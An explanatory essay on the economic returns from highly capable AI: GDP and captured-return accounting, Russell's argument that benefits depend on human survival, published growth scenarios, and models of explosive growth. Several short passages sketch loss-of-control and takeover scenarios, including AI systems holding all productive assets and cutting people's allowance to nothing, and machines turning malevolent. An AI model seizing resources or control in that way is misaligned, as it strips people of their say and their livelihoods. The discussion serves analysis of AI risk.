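# The economic returns from highly capable AI, and how far they depend on human society

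## What counts as a return from AI, and five ways it can depend on people

Highly capable AI is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Much of the literature uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, often in the stricter sense of machines that match or exceed people in every relevant dimension. Projections of what highly capable AI would add to world output range from about one per cent to many times the present total.

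The economic gains from AI may depend on people. A company that automates its whole workforce may still want customers, and its investors want courts to recognise their shares. If a careless deployment of AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect the returns. Researchers disagree about whether this prospect gives AI developers enough reason to be careful, partly because "returns" can mean several quantities that do not rise and fall together.

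### Measuring a gain

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Suppose lawyers in a town check 1,000 tenancy agreements a year for $300 each, which adds $300,000 to GDP. An AI developer then offers the same check for $10, and the townspeople buy 5,000 a year, which adds $50,000. The town now gets five times as many checks, but they add only one-sixth as much to GDP. Statisticians correct for this with real GDP, which values output at constant prices and is the measure that growth projections normally use. At the old price, the 5,000 checks would count as $1.5 million, which overstates their value because most of the new buyers would not have paid $300.

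GDP misses consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would have paid minus what the buyer did pay. A tenant who would have paid $300 and pays $10 is $290 better off. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects advanced AI to widen the gap between price and benefit, since an abundant digital good can be immensely beneficial at a price near zero, and a monopolised input can sell for a high price while doing harm. Ruan proposes measuring value by how much something adds to people's lasting capability to live well. The proposal has no equations or calibration yet, so it does not provide an alternative figure.

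Profit is revenue minus cost. If each check costs the developer $4 to run, selling 5,000 of them at $10 each makes a profit of $30,000.

The total gain is all the output or welfare that AI adds, whoever receives it. The captured return is the part that a given party, such as a developer or an investor, receives. In the town, if the first 1,000 tenants would have paid exactly $300 and the 4,000 new ones $100 on average, tenants gain $650,000 a year. The lawyers lose $300,000 in fees, but if they find other work that pays $200,000, they are $100,000 worse off. With the developer's $30,000 included, the total gain is $580,000, of which the developer captures about 5 per cent. The figures are invented, and a developer with no competitors could charge more and keep more. But the two quantities can differ greatly, and an argument about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

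Most of these gains lie in the future, so comparing them requires a present value, which is what a stream of future income is worth today. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future income is marked down. At 5 per cent, $100 due in ten years is worth $100/1.05¹⁰, or about $61, now. A constant income that never ends is worth the yearly amount divided by the rate, so the developer's $30,000 a year has a present value of $600,000 at 5 per cent and $1 million at 3 per cent. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, says much of economics uses rates in that range. Leigh thinks such rates suit streams of income but are hard to reconcile with concern for the survival of future generations. His view is understandable, because at 5 per cent about nine-tenths of the value of a perpetual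 income comes from its first fifty years. Whether anyone is alive in the twenty-second century therefore makes very little financial difference to an investor who discounts at that rate.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a release might earn its developer $1 billion but carry a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, when the developer has only $20 billion to lose. The expected damage is $5 billion, of which the developer bears $0.2 billion. On average, the developer gains $0.8 billion while society as a whole loses $4 billion, leaving aside what customers gain. The Australian Treasury lecture applies the same reasoning to extinction, arguing that an extra unit of safety effort is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it, so private actors will tend to invest too little in it.

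### The argument from survival, and the magnet

The case for thinking that self-interest favours caution is short:

1. The gains from highly capable AI are vast.
2. People can collect them only if human society persists.
3. So anyone who wants the gains has reason not to endanger human society.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, came close to saying this in an October 2019 magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He was answering the AI researcher Oren Etzioni and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who had both replied to warnings about AI by pointing to benefits such as safer cars and fewer medical errors. Russell thought they had the matter backwards, because without benefits nobody would be working on AI and there would be no danger to discuss. He also argued that "if the risks are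 not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits", which is a strong form of the second premise.

His example was nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several European countries abandoned it or announced plans to, and between 1991 and 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. This supports the claim that an industry can lose its returns through an accident that nearly everyone survives, as happened in Italy, where the government had given up nuclear power by 1990. That claim is milder than the premise, but it may worry shareholders more, because a much smaller disaster could cause the loss.

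Russell has attached this condition to the benefits ever since. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a Senate subcommittee that the potential benefits of "(safe) AGI" (his brackets) are enormous. Five months later, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, began the corresponding line with "Handled well". He put it more bluntly in Shanghai, telling Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*, that "the only technology that has value" is AI that stays under human control and that people can trust.

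Critch and Krueger (2020) also state the premise in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They list what AI might do for poverty, medicine and clean energy, and then observe that after an extinction "humanity ceases or fails to ever enjoy these marvelous benefits". They draw a conclusion about which research to do. Neither they nor Russell predict that companies will be careful, and Russell asks for regulation in both Senate documents.

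He has good reason to ask, because Russell also draws the opposite inference from the first premise. In the July 2023 testimony, he imagines AI raising everyone on Earth to a respectable living standard, a prize that *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* values at $13.5 quadrillion. He then says, "This prize acts as a gigantic magnet in the future, pulling us forward." The force grows as the goal gets closer. *AI* (Russell, 2024), a talk to safety researchers, adds that each step makes it harder to stop or change direction.

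Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has written much the same. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he puts the money from AI at "literally trillions of dollars per year" and calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. He calls this a trap. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Russell's view that technology chief executives are in an "arms race" that could, at worst, end in human extinction.

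These two inferences are compatible, because the first concerns what people have reason to do and the second what the prize leads them to do, and people can have an excellent reason to slow down and still not do it. The weak spot is the word "anyone". The total gain may well depend on survival, but a developer deciding whether to release a system compares its own captured return from going ahead with what it would get by holding back while its rivals go ahead. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports Russell's account of the chief executives' position. Russell thinks they are frightened but "can't get out of the race condition", since one who paused alone would lose the company's business and then the job. By the same account, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said that they want to stop, provided everyone else does. Russell is describing other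 people's motives, so his account deserves some caution. If he is right, the argument from survival is sound as far as it goes, but the reason it gives the executives isn't strong enough to decide what they do, even though they know they have it.

### Five roles for people

The second premise, "human society persists," is also vague because it covers at least five roles that people fill. They work, buy, finance investment by saving, uphold a legal order that enforces ownership, and are the ones for whom output has value. One can separate these roles by removing people from one, keeping them in the other four, and seeing how the total gain and the captured return change. The cases that follow are thought experiments, not forecasts.

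**Workers.** The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", software copies of human minds, in which ordinary humans can no longer earn wages. According to an Econlib post summarising the prediction, humans still have a great life, and the ems dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. Output does not need human labour in this world, and the total gain is large. People receive their share of it as owners, so those who own nothing receive none.

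**Customers.** In the Slate Star Codex blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines one company that makes mining robots from steel and another that uses mining robots to make steel. Each buys from the other, so both can grow without selling anything to households. Alexander worried that such loops might form with no humans in them. In a reply on Consulting by RPM (2016), the economist Robert Murphy objected that somebody owns the iron ore, and if humans do, the robots cannot multiply without human approval.

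Combining the two gives an economy with no human customers but fully enforced human property rights. The owners of the ore could charge for it and save the money. GDP would rise because new robots count as investment. Consumer benefit would stay at zero until someone took something out of the loop and used it.

**Savers.** Suppose a charitable foundation owns an AI developer that pays for its data centres out of its own revenue. No household lends it money or forgoes a dividend, but staff, customers, courts and beneficiaries are all still in place. The absence of household savers reduces neither the total gain nor the foundation's return. A developer whose costs exceed its revenue does need other people's savings, at least until its revenue catches up.

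**Citizens of a legal order.** If a government seizes a developer's data centres without compensation and keeps them running with the same staff and customers, the total gain may hardly change at first, but the former shareholders' captured return drops to nothing. Dependence on a legal order mainly affects the captured return, though it can later reduce the total gain if the seizure deters investors from funding new data centres. Murphy's answer to Alexander relies entirely on such an order, because owning the ore stops the robots only if someone can enforce the ownership.

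**Beneficiaries.** This role is the hardest to isolate, because removing people as beneficiaries also removes them as workers and consumers. Ruan describes a case in which everyone is still alive, but an AI system becomes very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create or intensify. People hold jobs, buy, save and honour contracts, and GDP and profit both rise, yet nobody's life gets any better. The limiting case would be Alexander's loop with every human removed. It could continue producing, and its accounts would show growth if machines still kept them. Whether that growth would be worth anything depends on whether the machines have a welfare of their own. Ruan starts from human and planetary flourishing and would revise the theory if credible evidence of sentience in AI appeared.

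### Extinction and loss of control

Human extinction would permanently leave no one to fill any of the five roles. Recessions, wars and pandemics are followed by recovery, according to the Australian Treasury lecture, but extinction ends all future welfare, a loss represented there by a survival term that switches from one to zero. The second premise is most secure in this case, because no human would be left to receive whatever the machines went on producing.

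A society can also survive but lose control of the gains. The "loss-of-control transition", in Russell's phrase as Gardels reports it, is the point after which people "no longer have a say in what happens". The scenarios beyond that point range from disruptive cyberattacks on infrastructure to extinction. Between these extremes, billions of people could be alive while someone else, or some machine, decides where the returns go.

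Suppose that AI systems come to hold all productive assets and grant every person a comfortable allowance. The total gain to people is then positive, perhaps very large, but the captured return of the old shareholders is zero. If the allowance is then cut to nothing, output stays just as high but people get none of it. Human society persists in both cases, so its persistence is not sufficient for people to collect the gains, though it is necessary. An investor who considers only extinction overlooks the risk of losing all their assets while society survives, which could happen more easily.

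Control can also pass to a few people. The Australian Treasury lecture warns of a government or corporation whose machine intelligence gives it an advantage so overwhelming that competition and political correction stop working. Most people would then lose their say. The argument from survival would give a developer that expected to be that corporation no reason to hold back, since society would survive and the developer would still earn its returns.

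## How large the projected gains are

The argument from survival starts from the claim that the gains from highly capable AI are vast, but published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of several hundred. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years. The $13.5 quadrillion that Stuart Russell calls a magnet is near the top, and it assumes a world economy almost ten times its present size. A few assumptions account for most of this gap, and readers can check the effect of each with simple arithmetic.

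### Counting tasks

Most of the lower estimates treat the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Three numbers decide how much AI adds:

1. the share of tasks that AI can do, where each task counts in proportion to what the economy spends on it;
2. the share of that work on which firms actually use AI;
3. the average saving in cost when they do.

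Multiplying the three gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, justifies the multiplication with a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result in growth accounting. If a task takes up 2 per cent of all spending and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 0.2 per cent fewer resources, freeing them to produce something else. The theorem is exact only for small changes. A large fall in cost also changes how much of each task people buy, and the multiplication does not account for this.

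Acemoglu takes his first two numbers from other researchers. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one study gives him about 20 per cent of tasks as exposed to AI, and another gives him 23 per cent as the part of those that counts. That leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy's work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put his result at about 0.07 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, or 0.7 per cent over a decade, which implies an average saving of about 15 per cent:

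0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

Of every $100 the economy spends, AI could help with $20 worth of work, firms would find it profitable to use AI for $4.60 of that, and they would save about 70 cents. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because a more productive economy attracts investment. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu projects a GDP gain of about 1 per cent over ten years, and compares this with an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year.

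The forum post accepts that the equation is simple but objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while leaving out the channels through which most of that effect would come. This is a fair complaint, because the method counts only savings on existing work. Its three numbers do not include any gains from faster research or new products. Over a single decade, though, the omission may be fairly small, because faster research takes years to show up in output.

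The inputs are also getting old. The estimate of 20 per cent comes from work on what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could do with extra software around it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and recent studies of businesses that adopted generative AI, but its measure of exposure draws on work by the same research team that he relied on. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It also projects a small gain, which Karger and colleagues give as 1.5 per cent of GDP by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075.

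### The Anthropic scenarios

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI developer, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same accounting with a much wider range of inputs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues model the United States up to the start of 2030. They distinguish a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as one contract review. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 per cent of the economy's tasks by weight and that workers or firms use it on 10 per cent of the instances of those tasks, so it has a part in 1.4 per cent of all the work people do. The paper's three scenarios diverge from that starting point.

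| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth a year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| US GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1tn | $36.3tn | $44.4tn |

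A logarithmic gain of 0.30 means that work done with AI is about 35 per cent more productive, and 0.80 means that it is more than twice as productive. The shares of tasks refer to work that people did before AI, and labour earns 60 per cent of income, so the formula needs an extra factor of 0.6. For the substantial scenario it gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or about 3 per cent. The paper solves the model exactly for its published results, since the approximation gets worse as the changes get bigger, but even in the extreme scenario the two are close (14.4 per cent by multiplication, 13.4 in the full model).

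Multiplying the modest scenario's inputs gives a gain of 0.7 per cent by 2030, which equals Acemoglu's total for a decade. The mid-2026 readings, combined with that scenario's gain per instance, already give 0.25 per cent, about a third of his total. His estimate therefore looks low, unless adoption stalls or the savings measured in trials fail to appear in ordinary firms. The second is a real possibility, because the gain per instance is the input that Korinek and colleagues know least about. They took it from field trials and from firms at the frontier, and it is about a quarter of what another study estimated from conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude.

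The three inputs are 2.5, 3 and about 2.7 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The projected gain in GDP is the product of these inputs, so it is 20 times as large. Two economists who disagree only moderately about what AI can do, how fast firms will adopt it and how much it saves can therefore publish very different projections.

In a survey of 10,980 American adults that accompanies the paper, respondents disagreed widely on the third input alone, which is how much AI would speed up the work it is suited to. About three in ten expected no speed-up, which would make the product of the inputs zero, while nearly half expected the work to take half as long or less. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions into the model, reports that the typical respondent's answers put GDP in 2030 about 10 per cent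 above the path without AI.

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in all three scenarios, and the difference comes from extra capital, meaning machines, buildings and data centres. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 per cent above its path without AI by 2030. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the extra capital is worth about two years' GDP, or some $65 trillion. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, and building the extra capital over three years would take about $22 trillion a year on top of normal investment, which is more than two-thirds of current US GDP.

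Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that automated cognitive work mostly needs computing power, which firms can finance on a world market and build in a year or two. That is a reasonable argument for assuming some extra capital, but hardly for $65 trillion of new capital, and this may be the least plausible part of the scenario. GDP also includes spending to replace worn-out capital. At the model's depreciation rate of 5 per cent a year, replacing the new capital as it wore out would take more than $3 trillion of the extra $11 trillion in annual output.

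Faster research adds very little to any of these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent above its path without AI, partly because research still needs physical work that AI cannot do in the model, and partly because discoveries build up slowly. The model also has no feedback from research to automation, so better ideas never produce better AI, and the authors say their innovation effects are probably a lower bound. Several economists who read a draft had the same concern. Growth of 15.4 per cent is about half of the 30 per cent a year that counts as explosive, and the model cannot reach that threshold without the feedback.

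Korinek and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The 32.4 per cent figure is conditional on the inputs being right. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

The work was published by an AI developer, Anthropic, which has an interest in what people believe about its product. It is hard to say which way this would bias the numbers. Very fast growth appeals to investors, but the same scenario has 17.9 per cent unemployment among cognitive workers and gives nearly all of the extra income to owners of capital, which would not help promote the product. The views are the authors' own, according to the paper, and they took comments from outside economists, including Acemoglu, without asking them to endorse the conclusions.

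The model's omissions probably matter more than who published it. It leaves out the drop in spending when workers lose their jobs, which reduces other firms' sales and can lead to further job losses, so it may understate the damage from a fast transition. It also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres and any rapid advance in robots, both of which could raise output. Because it excludes catastrophic risks, all three scenarios show what AI adds if nothing goes terribly wrong. In the extreme scenario, AI systems do 30 per cent of the work that people did in 2024. Someone deciding whether to deploy such systems at some risk of catastrophe can use the 32.4 per cent figure as the potential gain, but would need another source for the probability of catastrophe.

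### What forecasters expect

The study by Karger and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, gives probabilities, at least for the pace of AI progress. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average, much longer than most surveys.

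Respondents first gave their overall forecast for the American economy, then forecast the same quantities under three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists assigned a probability of 38.6 per cent to the slow scenario, 47.4 per cent to the middle one and 14.0 per cent to the rapid one.

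The median overall forecast was GDP growth of about 2.5 per cent a year up to 2030, against roughly 2 per cent in typical forecasts by governments and private firms. Under rapid progress, the medians for the same period range from 3.3 per cent among economists to 3.7 per cent among superforecasters and AI experts (the industry and policy groups together). The rapid-progress medians for 2045 to 2049 are 3.5 per cent among economists, 4.0 among superforecasters, 4.5 among the public and 5.3 among AI experts. Karger and colleagues sum up the experts' view as growth of around 4 per cent by 2050. The American economy has grown that fast before, by 4.06 per cent a year between 1951 and 1973. The economists' figures imply that faster growth under rapid progress would raise GDP in 2050 to $54.7 trillion, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast.

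Respondents were very uncertain about their forecasts. Each gave a low and a high figure, with a 10 per cent chance that growth would fall below the low one and a 10 per cent chance that it would exceed the high one. For 2045 to 2049 under rapid progress, the typical economist's range was 1 to 7 per cent a year and the typical AI expert's was 2.3 to 9.3 per cent. Some of the experts gave figures well above 10 per cent. The researchers found that the disagreement came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. This is evidence against the view that economists who expect small gains simply underestimate how capable the systems will become.

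The economists assume more capable AI than the extreme Anthropic scenario does, but predict less than a quarter of the growth. Slower adoption could account for the difference. Their median forecast for TFP growth under rapid progress is about 2 per cent a year up to 2030. This is 1 point a year more than Korinek and colleagues assume without AI, or about 5 per cent more over five years. With the extreme scenario's values for capability and savings, the task formula produces that 5 per cent if firms use AI on about a fifth of the work it could do (0.6 × 0.50 × 0.21 × 0.80 ≈ 0.05), whereas the scenario assumes three-fifths.

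When the researchers asked for reasons, respondents most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They cited electrification, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. These are sensible reasons to expect a delay of some years, but weaker reasons to expect 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, when firms would have had nearly twenty years to adopt systems that outdo people at most physical and cognitive work.

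The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. People who agree to spend eight hours forecasting the effects of AI may not be typical of their profession. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference to the results, but it cannot correct for other factors that influenced who took part.

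### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

Russell's figure doesn't come from a forecast. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, picks a goal and asks what reaching it would be worth. The goal is to give everyone on Earth a living standard that would be respectable in a rich country, which he sets, "somewhat arbitrarily", at the 88th percentile in the United States. World GDP would have to rise from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the increase has a present value of

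($750 trillion − $76 trillion) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

or $13.5 quadrillion. The division assumes that the extra $674 trillion arrives at once, in full, and continues for ever. Russell gives lower values for a gradual start, $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. A complete delay, in which nothing happens for twenty years and the full increase then arrives, would reduce the value further. So would a higher discount rate, as these present values in quadrillions of dollars show.

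| Discount rate | Full gain at once | Full gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.5 | 12.4 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| 7% | 9.6 | 2.5 |

The highest value is nine times the lowest, and the living standard is the same in every cell.

The sum holds the rest of the world economy at $76 trillion, but allowing for growth changes the result little. If output grew by 2 per cent a year without AI, it would reach $750 trillion in about 116 years, so AI would only bring that date forward. Counting just the gap between the two paths still gives about $12.5 quadrillion, because at a 5 per cent discount rate the years in which ordinary growth catches up are worth almost nothing today.

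The cost of building the required capital matters more. If the enlarged world economy needed as much capital per dollar of output as Korinek and colleagues assume for the United States, the extra output would require about $2.4 quadrillion of new capital. Replacing that capital as it wore out would cost about as much again in present value. Together, these costs would remove roughly a third of the $13.5 quadrillion. An economy with highly capable AI might need less capital per dollar of output, but robots, houses and hospitals would still cost money to build even if designing them were free.

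Russell's account of how the increase would come about is informal. In a lecture, he said that travelling to Australia in 1800 would have cost a billion dollars, taken ten years and probably killed the traveller, whereas in 2020 the trip cost $1,000 and took a day. He argued that general-purpose AI would do for schools, roads and surgery what airlines did for that trip. His argument relies only on AI using existing inventions more effectively and on a larger scale, with robots doing the physical work. The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. Russell admits that there are political and economic difficulties, that companies or countries might hoard the technology, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. He does not quantify any of these problems or the chance of reaching the goal.

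The $13.5 quadrillion is therefore best read as the value of a particular success, if it happens. It is a total gain in living standards across the world, and no developer could capture more than part of it. It still describes the incentive for developers reasonably well, because 1 per cent of it would be worth $135 trillion. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a December 2025 interview with Russell, gives the figure as $15 quadrillion. That equals $750 trillion divided by 5 per cent, so the larger number may include the world's existing output.

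### A chart with extinction on it

Russell's calculation appears in an essay about losing control of AI, but it leaves out the possibility of extinction. Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, include that possibility in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which the bank published in 2025. They plot American GDP per person from 1870 and extend it to 2050 along several paths. One continues the historical trend of about 1.9 per cent a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. A third shows a benign "singularity", in which machines keep getting smarter until they can produce everything and scarcity disappears. In the last, the machines turn malevolent and humanity dies out, which, as Thornhill notes in *Who's right about AI*, takes GDP to zero.

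Wynne and Derr call both extreme paths hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for giving either much weight. They consider the extra 0.3 points more reasonable, and describe the result, a few thousand dollars more per person by 2050, as "not earth shattering". That judgement depends partly on their choice of 0.3, the lowest figure in a range from economists at Goldman Sachs that goes up to 3.0 points a year, with a median of 1.5. Over ten years, an extra 0.3 points a year raises output by about 3 per cent, while an extra 1.5 points raises it by about 16 per cent.

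The extinction line is not based on a model. Its fall to zero is also an assumption, since machines could keep producing and trading with one another after everyone had died, although GDP per person would then be undefined. The chart is useful because it treats human survival as something that can vary, which the Anthropic scenarios do not. But Wynne and Derr assign no probabilities to their lines, so the chart shows how far apart the outcomes are without showing how to weigh an extra 3 or 16 per cent of output against even a small chance of extinction.

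## When growth could become explosive, and what would hold it back

Economists who think AI could speed up growth even more than in the extreme Anthropic scenario base their argument on two feedback loops. In one, some output is invested in machines that do people's work, and those machines produce more output. In the other, AI does research that improves AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count growth as explosive when world output in a year is more than 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recovery from a collapse. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles in under three years, and the roughly tenfold increase that Stuart Russell imagines would take about nine years.

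### Output that pays for its own workforce

For most of history, growth sped up because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1900, when the birth rate in richer countries stopped rising with income. The supply of labour has limited growth ever since, because an economy can turn its output into factories but not into adult workers. AI that could stand in for workers would remove this limit, because firms could buy as much of it as they could afford.

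Erdil and Besiroglu test the idea on a simple model with no technological progress:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers (human or AI), K is other capital such as buildings and machinery, and A is productivity, which stays constant. Doubling the workers alone raises output by 62 per cent, while doubling workers and capital together doubles it. Society saves a share s of its output and spends it on more capital and more AI workers, each of which costs c dollars to build. Growth then exceeds 30 per cent a year if

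c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

With a saving rate of 20 per cent, an AI worker would have to cost no more than about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000 by combining a best guess of how much computation the human brain does with the 2023 price of computer hardware.

Growth in this model is proportional to c^−0.7, where c is the cost of an AI worker, so at $150,000 per worker it would be about 6 per cent a year. The 30 per cent estimate also assumes that software can match the brain's efficiency and that depreciation is far below 30 per cent a year. The depreciation assumption is generous, because a chip that lasts five years loses a fifth of its value every year. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that computing power per dollar has improved about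 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Ten more years at that rate would make the same AI worker nearly 60 times cheaper. The 30 per cent figure depends too much on these assumptions to be a forecast, but it shows that enough cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth without new inventions.

### When growth accelerates

Growth in that model is fast but steady, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. For growth to accelerate, the economy also needs new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu's main model assumes that machines can do all the work, which leaves one kind of input, K, that now includes the AI workers:

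Y = A × K^β

Productivity A grows through research, according to an idea equation:

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of productivity, and I is the amount society invests in research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research spending helps, and is usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

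Suppose that society doubles both its capital and its research spending and keeps them at the new level. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^β. The extra research speeds up discovery for a while, until ideas have become hard enough to find that productivity grows at its old rate again. By then A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). Output has therefore risen by a factor of 2^(λ/φ + β). If this is more than 2, the economy can more than double its inputs in the next round, and so on. Growth accelerates when

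λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be 0.32, from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so the condition for explosive growth holds if β is above 0.68. If a second copy of every factory and AI worker would double output, β is 1, and doubling all resources eventually multiplies output by 2.5. Today, people do most of the work and money cannot buy more of them, so the exponent on capital is only about 0.3. Adding 0.32 gives 0.62, which means that doubling capital and research raises output by just 54 per cent, and the equations predict no explosive growth without AI workers.

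Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already shown that automating research could accelerate growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, some versions of the three economists' model reach a singularity, in which output becomes infinite within a finite time. In other versions, growth stays slow even though AI does nearly everything, because a few essential tasks are hard to automate.

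In 2026 Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a general test for economies with many loops, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. The first step is to list everything that can accumulate, such as chips, data and better algorithms. The next is to estimate the percentage by which a 1 per cent increase in each would speed up the accumulation of each of the others and of itself. These percentages form a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself, is greater than one. For an economy that accumulates only A and K, the test gives the earlier condition, λ/φ + β > 1. Loops can also sustain acceleration together when none could do so alone. In the American example, research contributes 0.32 and capital might contribute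 0.9, so the total exceeds one only if both loops operate.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

This assumes that machines can do every task. If they can't, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is defined as the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two things they use when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of zero, an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one steering wheel and four road wheels.

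In a hypothetical economy, labour is the only input and 100 workers each do one of 100 equally important tasks. AI then makes 30 of the tasks free and available in any quantity. The 30 workers who used to do them move to the other 70 tasks, so each of those tasks now gets 100/70, or about 1.43, workers.

- In fixed proportions, output rises 1.43 times, because the 70 human tasks limit it.
- At an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the tasks, which is one divided by the average of 1/quantity. The free tasks add nothing to that average and each human task adds 1/1.43, or 0.7. The average is (70 × 0.7)/100 = 0.49, so output rises 1/0.49 = 2.04 times.
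- At an elasticity of one, output is the geometric mean, which multiplies the tasks together. An unlimited quantity of any task then makes output unlimited.

If the elasticity σ is below one and a share α of tasks is free, output can rise by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same limit for the output of AI research.

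| Share of tasks that are free | Fixed proportions | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 2.04 times | 5.9 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 98 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10 billion times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, increasing the share of tasks that AI can do from 30 to 60 per cent raises the limit about threefold. Going from 90 to 99 per cent raises it a hundredfold, so most of the potential gain comes from the last few tasks.

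This is the core of what economists call the weak-link argument. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the idea to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the gasket whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply it to AI, using a model of the American economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving tasks from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, automation accounts for about half of past economic growth.

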